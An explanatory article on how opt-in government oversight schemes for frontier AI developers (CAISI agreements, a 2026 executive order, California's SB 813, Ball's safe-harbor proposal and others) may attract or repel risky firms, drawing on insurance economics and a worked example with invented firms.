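# Adverse selection in opt-in government oversight of AI developers

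## What an opt-in oversight scheme is, and what adverse selection means

In an opt-in oversight scheme, a government, or a private body it has licensed, examines the work of artificial intelligence (AI) developers that agree to take part, and the scheme binds only those developers. Such schemes mostly concern frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

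A compulsory rule covers careful and careless companies alike, at least on paper, but an opt-in scheme covers only the companies that like its terms, and those may not be the ones that most need oversight. Economists know this problem from insurance, where customers choose whether to buy cover and often know more about their own risks than the insurer does. The terms economists use for insurance mostly apply to AI oversight too, though some need adjusting.

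### The bargain

An opt-in scheme specifies what a developer submits to, what relief it gets in return, and what happens if it declines. Relief here means anything a developer gains by joining, such as protection from lawsuits, exemption from rules, lighter enforcement or access to government business.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that shows all three terms. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that write safety and security standards. A developer that opts in meets one body's standards and accepts a yearly audit. Its relief is a safe harbor, a rule that bars or limits legal claims against a party that has met stated conditions. Here the rule bars tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing the developer's models. A developer that declines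 stays under ordinary tort law, where a judge or jury may decide, after the harm, whether it took reasonable care.

The relief in Ball's proposal does not cover claims under civil rights, consumer protection or other statutes, or claims over harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes from internal testing and defrauds people. A developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the protection. The private body can also withdraw it for non-compliance.

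Ball also considers weaker versions. The safe harbor could cover only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume it took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a different kind of safe harbor, which rewards candor. A company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

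Under Ball's proposal, a developer that declines to join remains exposed to misuse lawsuits, so the disadvantage of declining differs a great deal from one company to the next. Under other schemes, a developer that declines might face stricter default rules, lost sales or official pressure. Where declining has almost no disadvantage, the relief alone has to attract developers.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers to dominate a market. Penalizing all risk-taking led to socially unwanted outcomes in some versions of the race. Letting developers choose whether to make safety pledges, and punishing those that broke them, did well in every modelled version of a short race. This result is theoretical and depends on someone actually imposing the punishment. Ball gives a different reason for letting developers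 choose. He wants the opt-in system to compete with ordinary tort law so that companies can judge for themselves which is better, which he calls a kind of market test. But a company's choice may reflect how much harm it expects to cause, so a popular scheme is not necessarily a good one.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when the terms of an offer attract the wrong participants, because they know their own quality or risk better than whoever makes the offer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained it with used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars for sale are worse on average than the cars on the road. Buyers come to expect this and offer less, so owners of middling cars stop selling too.

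Akerlof's example shows that this process can stop all sales. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner values a car at its quality, and that buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. The same happens at any other price *p*, because the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at 3*p*/4. That is always less than *p*, so no cars sell.

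In insurance, the buyer holds the private knowledge. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) examines the most generous health plan that Harvard University offered its employees. Until 1994, Harvard covered enough of the cost that a family paid only about $500 a year more for this plan than for a cheaper one, and about 20% of employees chose it. Harvard then switched to contributing the same dollar amount to every plan, for half its employees in 1995 and for the rest in 1996. The extra cost to a family rose to about $1,000 and then to more than $2,000, and enrollment fell to 15% and then to 9%. The people who left were younger and healthier than those who stayed, so the plan lost money in both years. Its premium would have had to rise steeply again, so Harvard and the insurer closed it.

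Cutler and Zeckhauser also studied state and local employees in Massachusetts, where the process was slower. Of the people who left the generous plan there for a cheaper one, 43% came from the lowest-spending quarter of its members. People who joined the generous plan had roughly average treatment costs, so adverse selection came almost entirely from low-cost members leaving.

An opt-in AI oversight scheme that offers a safe harbor resembles insurance. The cost of audits and safeguards is the premium, and protection from lawsuits is the coverage. A developer that expects its models to cause a lot of harm gains more from that protection than one that expects little. If the auditor cannot tell the two apart and both get the same terms, the riskier developer has more reason to join. If audits then become more expensive, the safer developer may leave first because it expected few lawsuits anyway.

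The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, an insurer that attracts bad risks loses money and soon finds out. When a government shields a careless developer, the loss falls on injured people who can no longer sue, so the government doesn't see a budget shortfall that would reveal it has the wrong members. Second, auditors try to discover what the developer knows, which Akerlof's buyers could not do. Ball expects some gap in knowledge to persist between developers and any oversight body, though a smaller one if the body has specialized staff and tools. Adverse selection can arise only from the gap that remains.

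It is also unclear how well developers know their own risk. Ball notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the dangers, a form of the "winner's curse", in which a bidder wins an auction because he has overestimated the prize. Underestimating the dangers makes a developer more dangerous, and such a developer would also see little need for legal protection, so it might decline a safe harbor.

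### Favorable selection and moral hazard

Favorable selection is the opposite pattern, in which the more careful participants join. Economists usually call it "advantageous" or "propitious" selection. Hemenway (1992), in *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, argued that some people avoid risk in general, and so both take precautions and buy insurance, while risk seekers tend to do neither. In survey data, he found that drivers who bought liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive. Liability cover is perhaps the closest insurance parallel to a safe harbor, since both protect the holder against claims by other people.

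Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, measured the pattern in Medigap, the private insurance that fills gaps in Medicare, the US public health program for older people. After adjusting for Medigap's price, they found that people who had it spent about $4,000 less on medical care than people who didn't. Among people in equally good health, those with Medigap spent about $2,000 more. This suggests that healthier people were more likely to buy it.

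Fang and colleagues also explain that the pattern requires a trait that makes people more likely to buy cover and is associated with lower risk. In their data, cognitive ability mattered most, and income, education and planning horizons also contributed. Risk aversion did not explain the pattern. For AI developers, the equivalent trait might be size or administrative competence. A company with a large compliance department finds an audit easier to pass, and it may also have fewer accidents, even if its managers are no more cautious by temperament.

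Moral hazard occurs when a participant takes less care after joining because the scheme shields it from the consequences. A developer might join with good safeguards and then spend less on detecting misuse, since the victims of misuse can no longer sue it. Ball's exclusions for recklessness and gross negligence would remove protection in the worst cases, but ordinary carelessness would remain protected as long as the developer kept passing its audits.

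*Advantageous Selection* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, separates moral hazard from selection by asking whether a passenger should worry if the taxi driver isn't wearing a seat belt. A driver without a belt has more to lose in a crash and so has a reason to drive more carefully, which is moral hazard in reverse. But people who skip seat belts are probably less careful in general, which is a selection effect. The post concludes that the selection effect is stronger and the passenger should worry. It gives no data on taxi drivers, but it notes that life insurers charge less per unit for larger policies because people who buy a lot of life insurance tend to look after themselves.

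Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to separate in real data. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) describes a common test, which checks whether people with more insurance make more claims. If they do, worse risks may have bought more cover, which is adverse selection, or cover may have made people careless, which is moral hazard. If they make fewer claims, that points to favorable selection, even if moral hazard is also present. A similar result would be less informative to an AI regulator. If certified developers had fewer incidents than uncertified ones, safer companies might have joined, or the audits might have made them safer.

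### The two worries

Critics of opt-in schemes can have either of two worries. One is that careless firms will join to get the legal shield. This is adverse selection in the insurer's sense, and it harms people who would otherwise have had a claim. The other is that the riskiest firms will never join, so auditors will spend their time on the companies that need it least. This is favorable selection, which is good for an insurer, since an insurer need not care what happens to the people it does not cover. It is a problem for a government trying to prevent accidents, because firms outside the scheme can still cause them.

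An example with invented figures shows how the worries relate. Firm A sells a chatbot to millions of people and does little to prevent misuse. It expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, and joining the scheme would cost $10 million. It joins, does the minimum needed to pass its audits, and keeps the liability shield. Firm B has built a more dangerous model and takes even fewer precautions, but it has hardly any assets. Because it is close to judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, it expects lawsuits to cost it only $2 million a year and declines to join.

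Firm A is an example of a careless firm joining the scheme for a shield, and Firm B is an example of one of the riskiest firms staying out. A single firm can't be an example of both, because it can't be inside and outside the scheme at the same time, but the industry made up of A and B has both problems.

This conclusion holds if a scheme covers whole companies, as Ball recommends. If a scheme certified individual models, a developer could submit a low-risk model and leave out a dangerous one, and both worries could then apply to the same company.

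The distinction matters because the obvious remedies conflict. Stricter audits or a narrower shield would force Firm A to improve or leave, but would give Firm B less reason to join. More generous relief might attract Firm B, but would also reward Firm A more for the same poor conduct. Ball accepts a version of this trade-off, writing that replacing the full safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption could well lead some companies to decline to join.

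### What makes a developer risky

Whether the riskiest developers join depends on what "riskiest" means, and people who discuss AI oversight use the word in at least three ways.

Risk can refer to the capability of a developer's models. A more capable model can do more damage, whether through misuse or through its own errors. Ball concentrates on frontier developers partly because new and dangerous capabilities are likely to appear there first. Developers' ranking by capability changes quickly. Ball estimates that a capability available only at high cost today becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about a year, so many more companies can afford it.

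Risk can also refer to the care a developer takes in testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, and watching for illicit use. Ball's rule that reckless developers lose the safe harbor concerns risk in this sense. By this measure, a developer with a mediocre model and no safeguards may be riskier than the company with the best model.

The third meaning concerns whether a developer can withdraw or correct a model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, restrict it or switch it off. It cannot do this with a published open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Ball points out that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor how they use the model. He still judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier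 probably outweighed the additional risks, but acknowledged that this could change.

Whether the riskiest developer has joined a scheme can therefore depend on how risk is measured. Suppose the company with the most capable model also has the largest safety staff and keeps the model on its own servers, while a smaller rival publishes the weights of a somewhat weaker model after light testing. If only the larger company joins, the riskiest developer is in the scheme when judged by capability, but outside it when judged by care or by the ability to withdraw a model.

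## What current AI schemes ask of developers and what they give back

Developers in current American schemes mainly provide early access to their models and get little legal protection in return. Bills and policy proposals include stronger protection. The terms for leaving a scheme also matter, because safer developers may be more likely to drop out, as lower-risk members were in the Massachusetts health plans.

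### CAISI's testing agreements

The oldest of these schemes began in 2024, when CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST described the memoranda as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. In May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements provide for evaluations before release and research on AI capabilities and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

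Digital Policy Alert reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) that CAISI can also assess a model after release, and that a developer may hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model's refusals can hide dangerous capabilities, so a version without them gives testers a better idea of what a thief or a determined misuser could get out of the model. Testing such a version narrows the gap in knowledge between the developer and the government, but the developer decides whether to supply it.

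The technology news site Tom's Hardware described the evaluations as voluntary and reported that the Commerce Department had counted more than 40 completed assessments, some of unreleased models.

CAISI can offer developers almost no legal relief. Its parent agency, NIST, does not regulate AI companies, so it has no rules to exempt them from, and an agreement with a federal agency does not stop an injured person from suing the company. A developer can hope for useful test results and some goodwill in Washington.

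A company that wants to leave can stop supplying models, and the government can change the terms. According to NIST, by the time of the May 2026 announcement the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI, which joined under the previous administration, now take part under the current one's priorities.

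### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second federal route, aimed at models that are good at hacking. The order gave three departments 60 days to set up the route: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

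The order has two parts that concern developers. One is a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". The other part is a voluntary framework, which works in steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
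2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government one week would still be within the order's terms. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period. For a developer racing its rivals, a delay of up to a month could be the main drawback of joining.

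The framework depends on developers coming forward. The NSA can test a released model without anyone's cooperation, but it can test a model still under development only if the developer asks. The order also uses only one of the three meanings of "risky" discussed earlier, capability, and its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. So would one with careless security and a model just under the threshold.

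The order gives developers no relief from lawsuits or state rules. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a developer that stays out breaks no rule. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order itself if an agency mishandled its model. Joining gives a developer a say in choosing the trusted partners. It might also help with sales, because the order tells CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order does not reserve those sales for developers that join.

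Skadden also thought the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A developer that shares this view might join early to influence the later rules.

The 60 days ran out on August 1, 2026, but the framework was still unpublished more than a month later. In a coalition letter on September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release it and argued that a federal process for reviewing frontier AI must be public. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies added relief, penalties or exit terms that the order lacks, or judge whether the terms would put off particular kinds of developer.

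### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

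The accord concerns how a company governs itself, while the June order concerns particular models. This should make it harder for a company to submit its safest product and hide a dangerous one, though that depends on how much the auditor gets to see. The accord's reported terms include no protection from lawsuits and no exemption from state or federal rules. A company that abandoned the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty.

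### California's SB 813

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered some of the strongest relief of any American AI bill. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 kept almost none of that relief.

Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored it. Under the March 26, 2025 version, the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would provide an affirmative defense, which defeats a lawsuit even if the claimant proves the rest of the case. The defense would cover claims for personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

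Dean Ball helped devise the idea and became a policy fellow at Fathom, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). But the bill's shield was much wider than the safe harbor in his paper. It covered more than harm from misuse, protected even reckless developers, and extended to companies that deployed the product.

The objections appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 29, 2025. The staff imagined a developer that sells certified self-driving software to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but uses the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either company. The staff also thought that companies using certified products would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that had found one might appear to have caused harm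 on purpose. Certified developers would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. These are moral hazard arguments, and the committee paid much less attention to which companies would seek the liability shield.

Three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, pointed out that the defense depended on whether the product had a certificate on the day of the injury, so a developer would keep the defense even if the certifier had already started to withdraw the certificate. The same rule would have discouraged a developer with a widely used product from leaving the scheme, because it would have lost protection against every later injury, including injuries from copies sold while the certificate was valid. A developer expecting many injuries would have had the most reason to stay.

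The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs in such suits, argued that the bill would add nothing useful. A company that met good private standards could already cite its compliance in court as evidence of reasonable care, and if the standards were poor, injured people would lose their claims for no good reason.

The main business lobbies also opposed the bill, despite its offer of near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about vague criteria such as "heightened care", and the trade association TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. But these groups represent many companies that would never need the immunity, and the developers most exposed to lawsuits might have viewed the offer more favorably.

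McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which only developers could use. According to the committee's analysis, he did so in response to the concerns it had described. The presumption would no longer apply once a claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Someone suing for negligence has to prove a lack of care anyway, so the presumption would probably have changed few outcomes. The same amendments clarified that the certificate would cover a specific model or application, not the company, so a developer could have certified only its safer products. The committee approved the bill 10–0. The next analysis, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), still described a presumption of reasonable care.

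The bill did not pass the legislature in 2025. That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would follow in 2026, with input from a variety of groups and a different type of legal protection. The version of January 5, 2026, appears to contain no legal protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists none in its summary, although its fiscal note still mentions the old presumption, and it does not explain the removal. The objections to immunity that had weakened the protection probably also led to its removal, since the Consumer Attorneys and the other consumer groups were still listed as opponents.

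TechNet now complained instead that the bill "lacks clear incentives". In 2025, Judiciary Committee staff had written that the reward for certification could simply be the trust of customers and government buyers. A June 2026 version of the bill would have set up a state commission to write a minimum standard, for compliance with state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for developers that went well beyond it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the advanced standard as a credible way for developers to show that they exceeded the minimum. The advanced standard would have offered a reputational reward that careful developers could earn more easily than careless ones.

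The lawsuit clause also dates from that summer. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July 1 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes McNerney accepted. Amendments on August 24 then removed the commission and both standards and made explicit that no company has to undergo an audit. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described these amendments in a letter that welcomed them but still opposed the bill.

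Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers may hire an IVO at market rates but do not have to. The audits check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law, which is a narrower question than whether its model is dangerous. The state must also publish a disclaimer that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which reduces the reputational value of an audit.

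The only remaining relief is one sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI. It makes the fact that someone performed an audit under one of the standards identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts could already do, the provision changes little.

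The Business Software Alliance thought that telling courts to consider audits could push companies into getting them defensively, so that a voluntary audit becomes an expected one. It asked for a clause stating that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law rules out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but it does not address the absence of an audit, so a claimant could still try to tell a jury that the developer never had one. If courts allow this, the law will put developers that choose not to be audited at a small disadvantage.

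The final clause should also attract different companies from the original shield. Under the 2025 draft, any certificate defeated a claim, so the protection was worth most to the developers that expected the most lawsuits. Under the final clause, an audit is merely relevant, so it helps a defendant only if the court finds it persuasive, and a thorough audit of a careful developer is more persuasive than a superficial one. This favors careful developers, but the benefit is so small that it may not attract many of them either.

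### Proposals that offer more

Ball's plan remains the most developed American proposal for giving developers legal protection in exchange for accepting oversight. A developer that left the plan would again be subject to ordinary tort law.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill from June 2025, would require much less of developers. It would protect them from civil suits over errors their AI products make when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the specification that guides the model's behavior and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses, performance and limits. It would also have to keep these documents up to date and tell professionals about known failures. A developer would lose the protection for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. The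 professional would remain responsible to the client.

The RISE Act involves no outside examiner. A developer with a poor product could qualify by describing it honestly, on the theory that a well-informed doctor will then know when not to trust it. Publishing documents costs far less than an audit, so most developers selling to professionals would probably qualify, and the bill would do little to separate careful developers from careless ones. Its effect on safety would depend on whether professionals read the documents and act on them.

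OpenAI asked for relief from state regulation rather than from lawsuits. In March 2025, its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government that would give companies relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat frontier developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI.

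OpenAI already had such an agreement, so this exemption would have rewarded it for something it had done a year earlier. A more general problem is that CAISI tests models but does not pass or fail companies. If joining alone were enough for the exemption, a developer whose model did badly in testing would get the same exemption as one whose model did well. A careless developer would also gain more than a careful one, because complying with state safety rules would have cost it more. Careless firms might therefore join for the exemption, just as they might join a scheme that offered immunity from lawsuits.

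### The terms side by side

| Scheme | What a developer submits | Relief | How a developer leaves | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models for testing before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | No legal relief; test results and goodwill | Stops supplying models | In operation since 2024 |
| June 2026 order and its framework | Models with strong cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the order; a say in choosing the partners | No exit terms in the order; taking part is voluntary | Order in force; framework unpublished as of September 9 |
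| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None reported | No legal penalty | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| SB 813 as signed | An optional audit by a state-designated auditor | A court may consider the audit | Stops commissioning audits | Law; auditor criteria due by 2028 |
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Certification of a model or application | Defense against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Loses the defense for later injuries | Abandoned |
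| Ball's plan | Compliance with private standards, yearly audits | Safe harbor from suits over user misuse | Returns to ordinary tort law | Proposal |
| RISE Act | Published documents about a model and its failures | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Stops publishing and loses immunity | Bill |
| OpenAI's 2025 requests | A federal testing agreement or a signature on the EU code | Exemption from state AI rules | Presumably loses the exemption | Proposal |

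In the table, the operating schemes give little legal relief, and most of those that would give a lot are only proposals. Judging by their public terms, none of the three federal schemes protects a developer from lawsuits. SB 813 became law only after losing the features that would have made it an exception, and its auditors may not start work for more than a year. The four strong forms of relief in the table come from a superseded draft, a policy paper, a bill that has not passed and a company's requests.

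The claim covers only legal relief in the United States. Companies may value other things more, such as access to government customers or a friendly administration, and the CAISI agreements would be hard to explain if legal relief were all that mattered. The EU code gives signatories a recognized way to show that they are complying with binding rules, which is a more substantial reward than any operating American scheme offers.

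A pure trade of testing for legal protection remains largely untried in AI. Researchers can already look for signs that risky developers stay out of voluntary testing, but they cannot yet observe careless developers joining an American scheme for legal protection, because no American scheme offers it. The available evidence on that second concern comes from economic theory and other industries.

Some legislators are moving toward requiring audits without offering developers anything in return. The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis describes SB 315, a bill passed by the Illinois legislature that requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year. It also describes a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire a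 federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, and federal officials could refer problems to the attorney general. SB 813 once paired private auditors with a liability shield, but the federal draft would make them mandatory for large developers.

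## How a developer decides whether to join

Under the draft Great American AI Act, large developers would have to hire an auditor, so they would decide only how to comply. In an opt-in scheme, a developer also decides whether to join, and it will presumably join when it expects to gain more than it loses. Writing that comparison as a formula helps show which terms attract careful developers and which attract careless ones.

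### The joining formula

Suppose a developer expects to pay *H* in damages each year for harm involving its models, and the scheme's relief removes a share *s* of those damages. Joining then saves the developer *sH* a year. It may also bring other gains, *G*, such as government contracts or a friendlier administration.

Against this the developer sets the yearly cost of compliance, *K*, which includes audit fees, staff time and any delay to its releases. It also risks embarrassment. If *q* is the chance that the review finds a serious fault, and *B* is what such a finding would cost in bad publicity, a lost certificate or evidence for a claimant's lawyers, then the expected cost of being found out is *qB*. The developer joins when

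*sH* + *G* > *K* + *qB*.

Under the CAISI agreements *s* is zero, so *G* has to exceed everything on the right. Under Ball's plan *s* would be large for a developer whose main legal worry is misuse by customers, and smaller for one that worries about its own systems escaping control, because his safe harbor doesn't cover that harm.

*H* measures what a company expects to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm it does. Ball points out that claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the injury. A rich American developer can therefore have a high *H* partly because of other people's carelessness, while a poor or distant company with a dangerous product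 can have a low one.

### When riskier developers gain more

Take two developers that face the same *s*, *G*, *K* and *B*. The riskier one expects to pay more damages (*H*₂ rather than *H*₁) and is more likely to fail the review (*q*₂ rather than *q*₁). Each one's net gain from joining is *sH* + *G* − *K* − *qB*. Subtracting the safer developer's net gain from the riskier one's leaves

*s*(*H*₂ − *H*₁) − *B*(*q*₂ − *q*₁).

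Under the sorting condition, *sH* rises with risk faster than *qB* does, so the riskier developer gains more from joining.

If reviewers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, *q* is the same for both, and any legal shield is worth more to the careless one. If a scheme offers no legal shield, *s* is zero, and reviewers with any skill at finding faults make joining less attractive to the careless developer. A government that offers a large shield therefore needs better reviewers than one that offers only goodwill.

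The condition only compares how much developers gain from joining. Each developer joins if its own net gain is above zero, which depends on *G* and *K* even though they cancel out of the subtraction. A scheme can therefore be more attractive to careful firms than to careless ones, and both may still join.

### Five invented firms

The firms and figures in this example are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year. The relief removes 80% of a member's damages (*s* = 0.8), compliance costs 20 (*K*), a serious finding costs 200 (*B*), and joining brings no other gains (*G* = 0).

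| Firm | Expected harm | Damages it expects to pay (*H*) | Chance of a serious finding (*q*) | Weak review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful large firm | 40 | 40 | 0.02 | Joins (+8) | Joins (+8) |
| Careless large firm | 120 | 120 | 0.1 if weak, 0.6 if strict | Joins (+56) | Stays out (−44) |
| Small careful firm | 30 | 5 | 0.02 | Stays out (−20) | Stays out |
| Foreign firm beyond the courts | 80 | 2 | 0.1 or more | Stays out (−38) | Stays out |
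| Open-weight firm | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | Stays out (−152) | Stays out |

By joining, the careful large firm saves 32 in damages, pays 20 for compliance and expects to lose 4 from a bad finding, which leaves it 8 better off. The careless large firm saves 96 in damages and also pays 20 for compliance. A weak review has a one in ten chance of catching it, so it expects to lose 20 from a bad finding and is 56 better off. A strict review has a six in ten chance of catching it, which raises the expected loss to 120, so the firm stays out.

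The other three firms decline under either review. The small firm is close to judgment-proof, so the shield saves it only 4, much less than an audit costs. American courts cannot make the foreign firm pay, so the shield is worth almost nothing to it. The open-weight firm would save 48, but the example assumes that reviewers treat its inability to recall a model as a serious fault.

The five firms are expected to cause a total harm of 330. Under weak review, the scheme's members account for 160 of this, or 48%. Under strict review, the only member is the careful large firm, which accounts for 40, or 12%. Weak review lets in the shield-seeker, which is the first of the two worries about opt-in schemes, and strict review leaves it outside, which is the second. The three firms that never join account for 52% of the harm in both cases.

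Small changes in the terms would push out the careful firm first. Under weak review, it leaves if compliance costs more than 28, but the careless firm stays until the cost reaches 76. Reducing the shield has a similar effect. The careful firm leaves when *s* falls below 0.6, while the careless one stays until *s* is about a third. If weaker protection made some firms decline, as Ball expects it might, the careful firm would be the one to leave, much like the low-cost members of the Massachusetts health plans.

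Mistakes by reviewers could also deter the careful firm, which can tolerate at most a 6% chance of a serious finding. If strict reviewers wrongly made a serious finding against one careful developer in ten, the careful firm would decline too, and the scheme would have no members.

### Why coverage differs from harm reduced

A scheme that covers 48% of expected harm does not necessarily prevent more harm than one that covers 12%. Members may keep behaving as they did before joining, or moral hazard may make them behave worse.

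Suppose the careful large firm spends 50 a year on safeguards, and that without them it would look exactly like the careless one. With no scheme, the safeguards save it 80 in damages, so they are worth the money. Inside the scheme it pays only a fifth of its damages, so they save it 16. They also reduce its chance of a serious finding under weak review from 10% to 2%, which is worth another 16. The total of 32 is less than the safeguards cost, so the firm would do better to stop paying for them. If it does, the industry's expected harm rises from 330 to 410, and coverage rises to 59% because both of the scheme's members are now careless.

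Strict review prevents this. A firm that gave up its safeguards would find membership too risky, so it would leave the scheme and pay 120 in damages. A firm that keeps its safeguards stays in the scheme at a total cost of 32. The safeguards are therefore worth 88 to the firm, slightly more than without any scheme. On these figures, the strict scheme gives developers a much better reason to take care, even though it has only a quarter of the coverage.

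Having the careless firm inside has some benefit, even under weak review. Each year the reviewers have a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault, and they could insist that the firm correct it. If the correction removed all of the firm's harm for the year, the expected benefit would be 12. In the example, this is much smaller than the harm done when a member drops its safeguards. But real safeguards may cost less than 50, and a member may keep them for reasons other than lawsuits, such as keeping its customers. Ball's rule that reckless developers lose the shield would also help, if a court agreed that dropping the safeguards was reckless.

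### Offering a choice of terms

In the example, every member gets the same bargain. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied what happens when sellers can offer several bargains and let customers sort themselves by choosing among them.

In their model, customers know their own chance of an accident and insurers do not. If everyone buys the same policy at the same price, low-risk people pay too much. A rival insurer can then offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Low-risk people accept, since a smaller payout matters less to someone who seldom has accidents, and high-risk people keep the fuller policy. The original insurer is left with only high-risk customers and loses money, so a single policy for everyone cannot last.

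The only arrangement that can last has two policies. High-risk people buy full cover at a price that reflects their own risk. Low-risk people get a cheaper rate but can buy only a limited amount of cover, set low enough that high-risk people don't want it. Customers reveal their risk by which policy they choose. Low-risk people lose out because they would like full cover at their own rate and cannot have it. High-risk people gain nothing, since they would pay the same if everyone else were high-risk too. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the arrangement can collapse if high-risk people are rare, because some insurer can then offer a shared policy that both groups prefer. That policy cannot last either.

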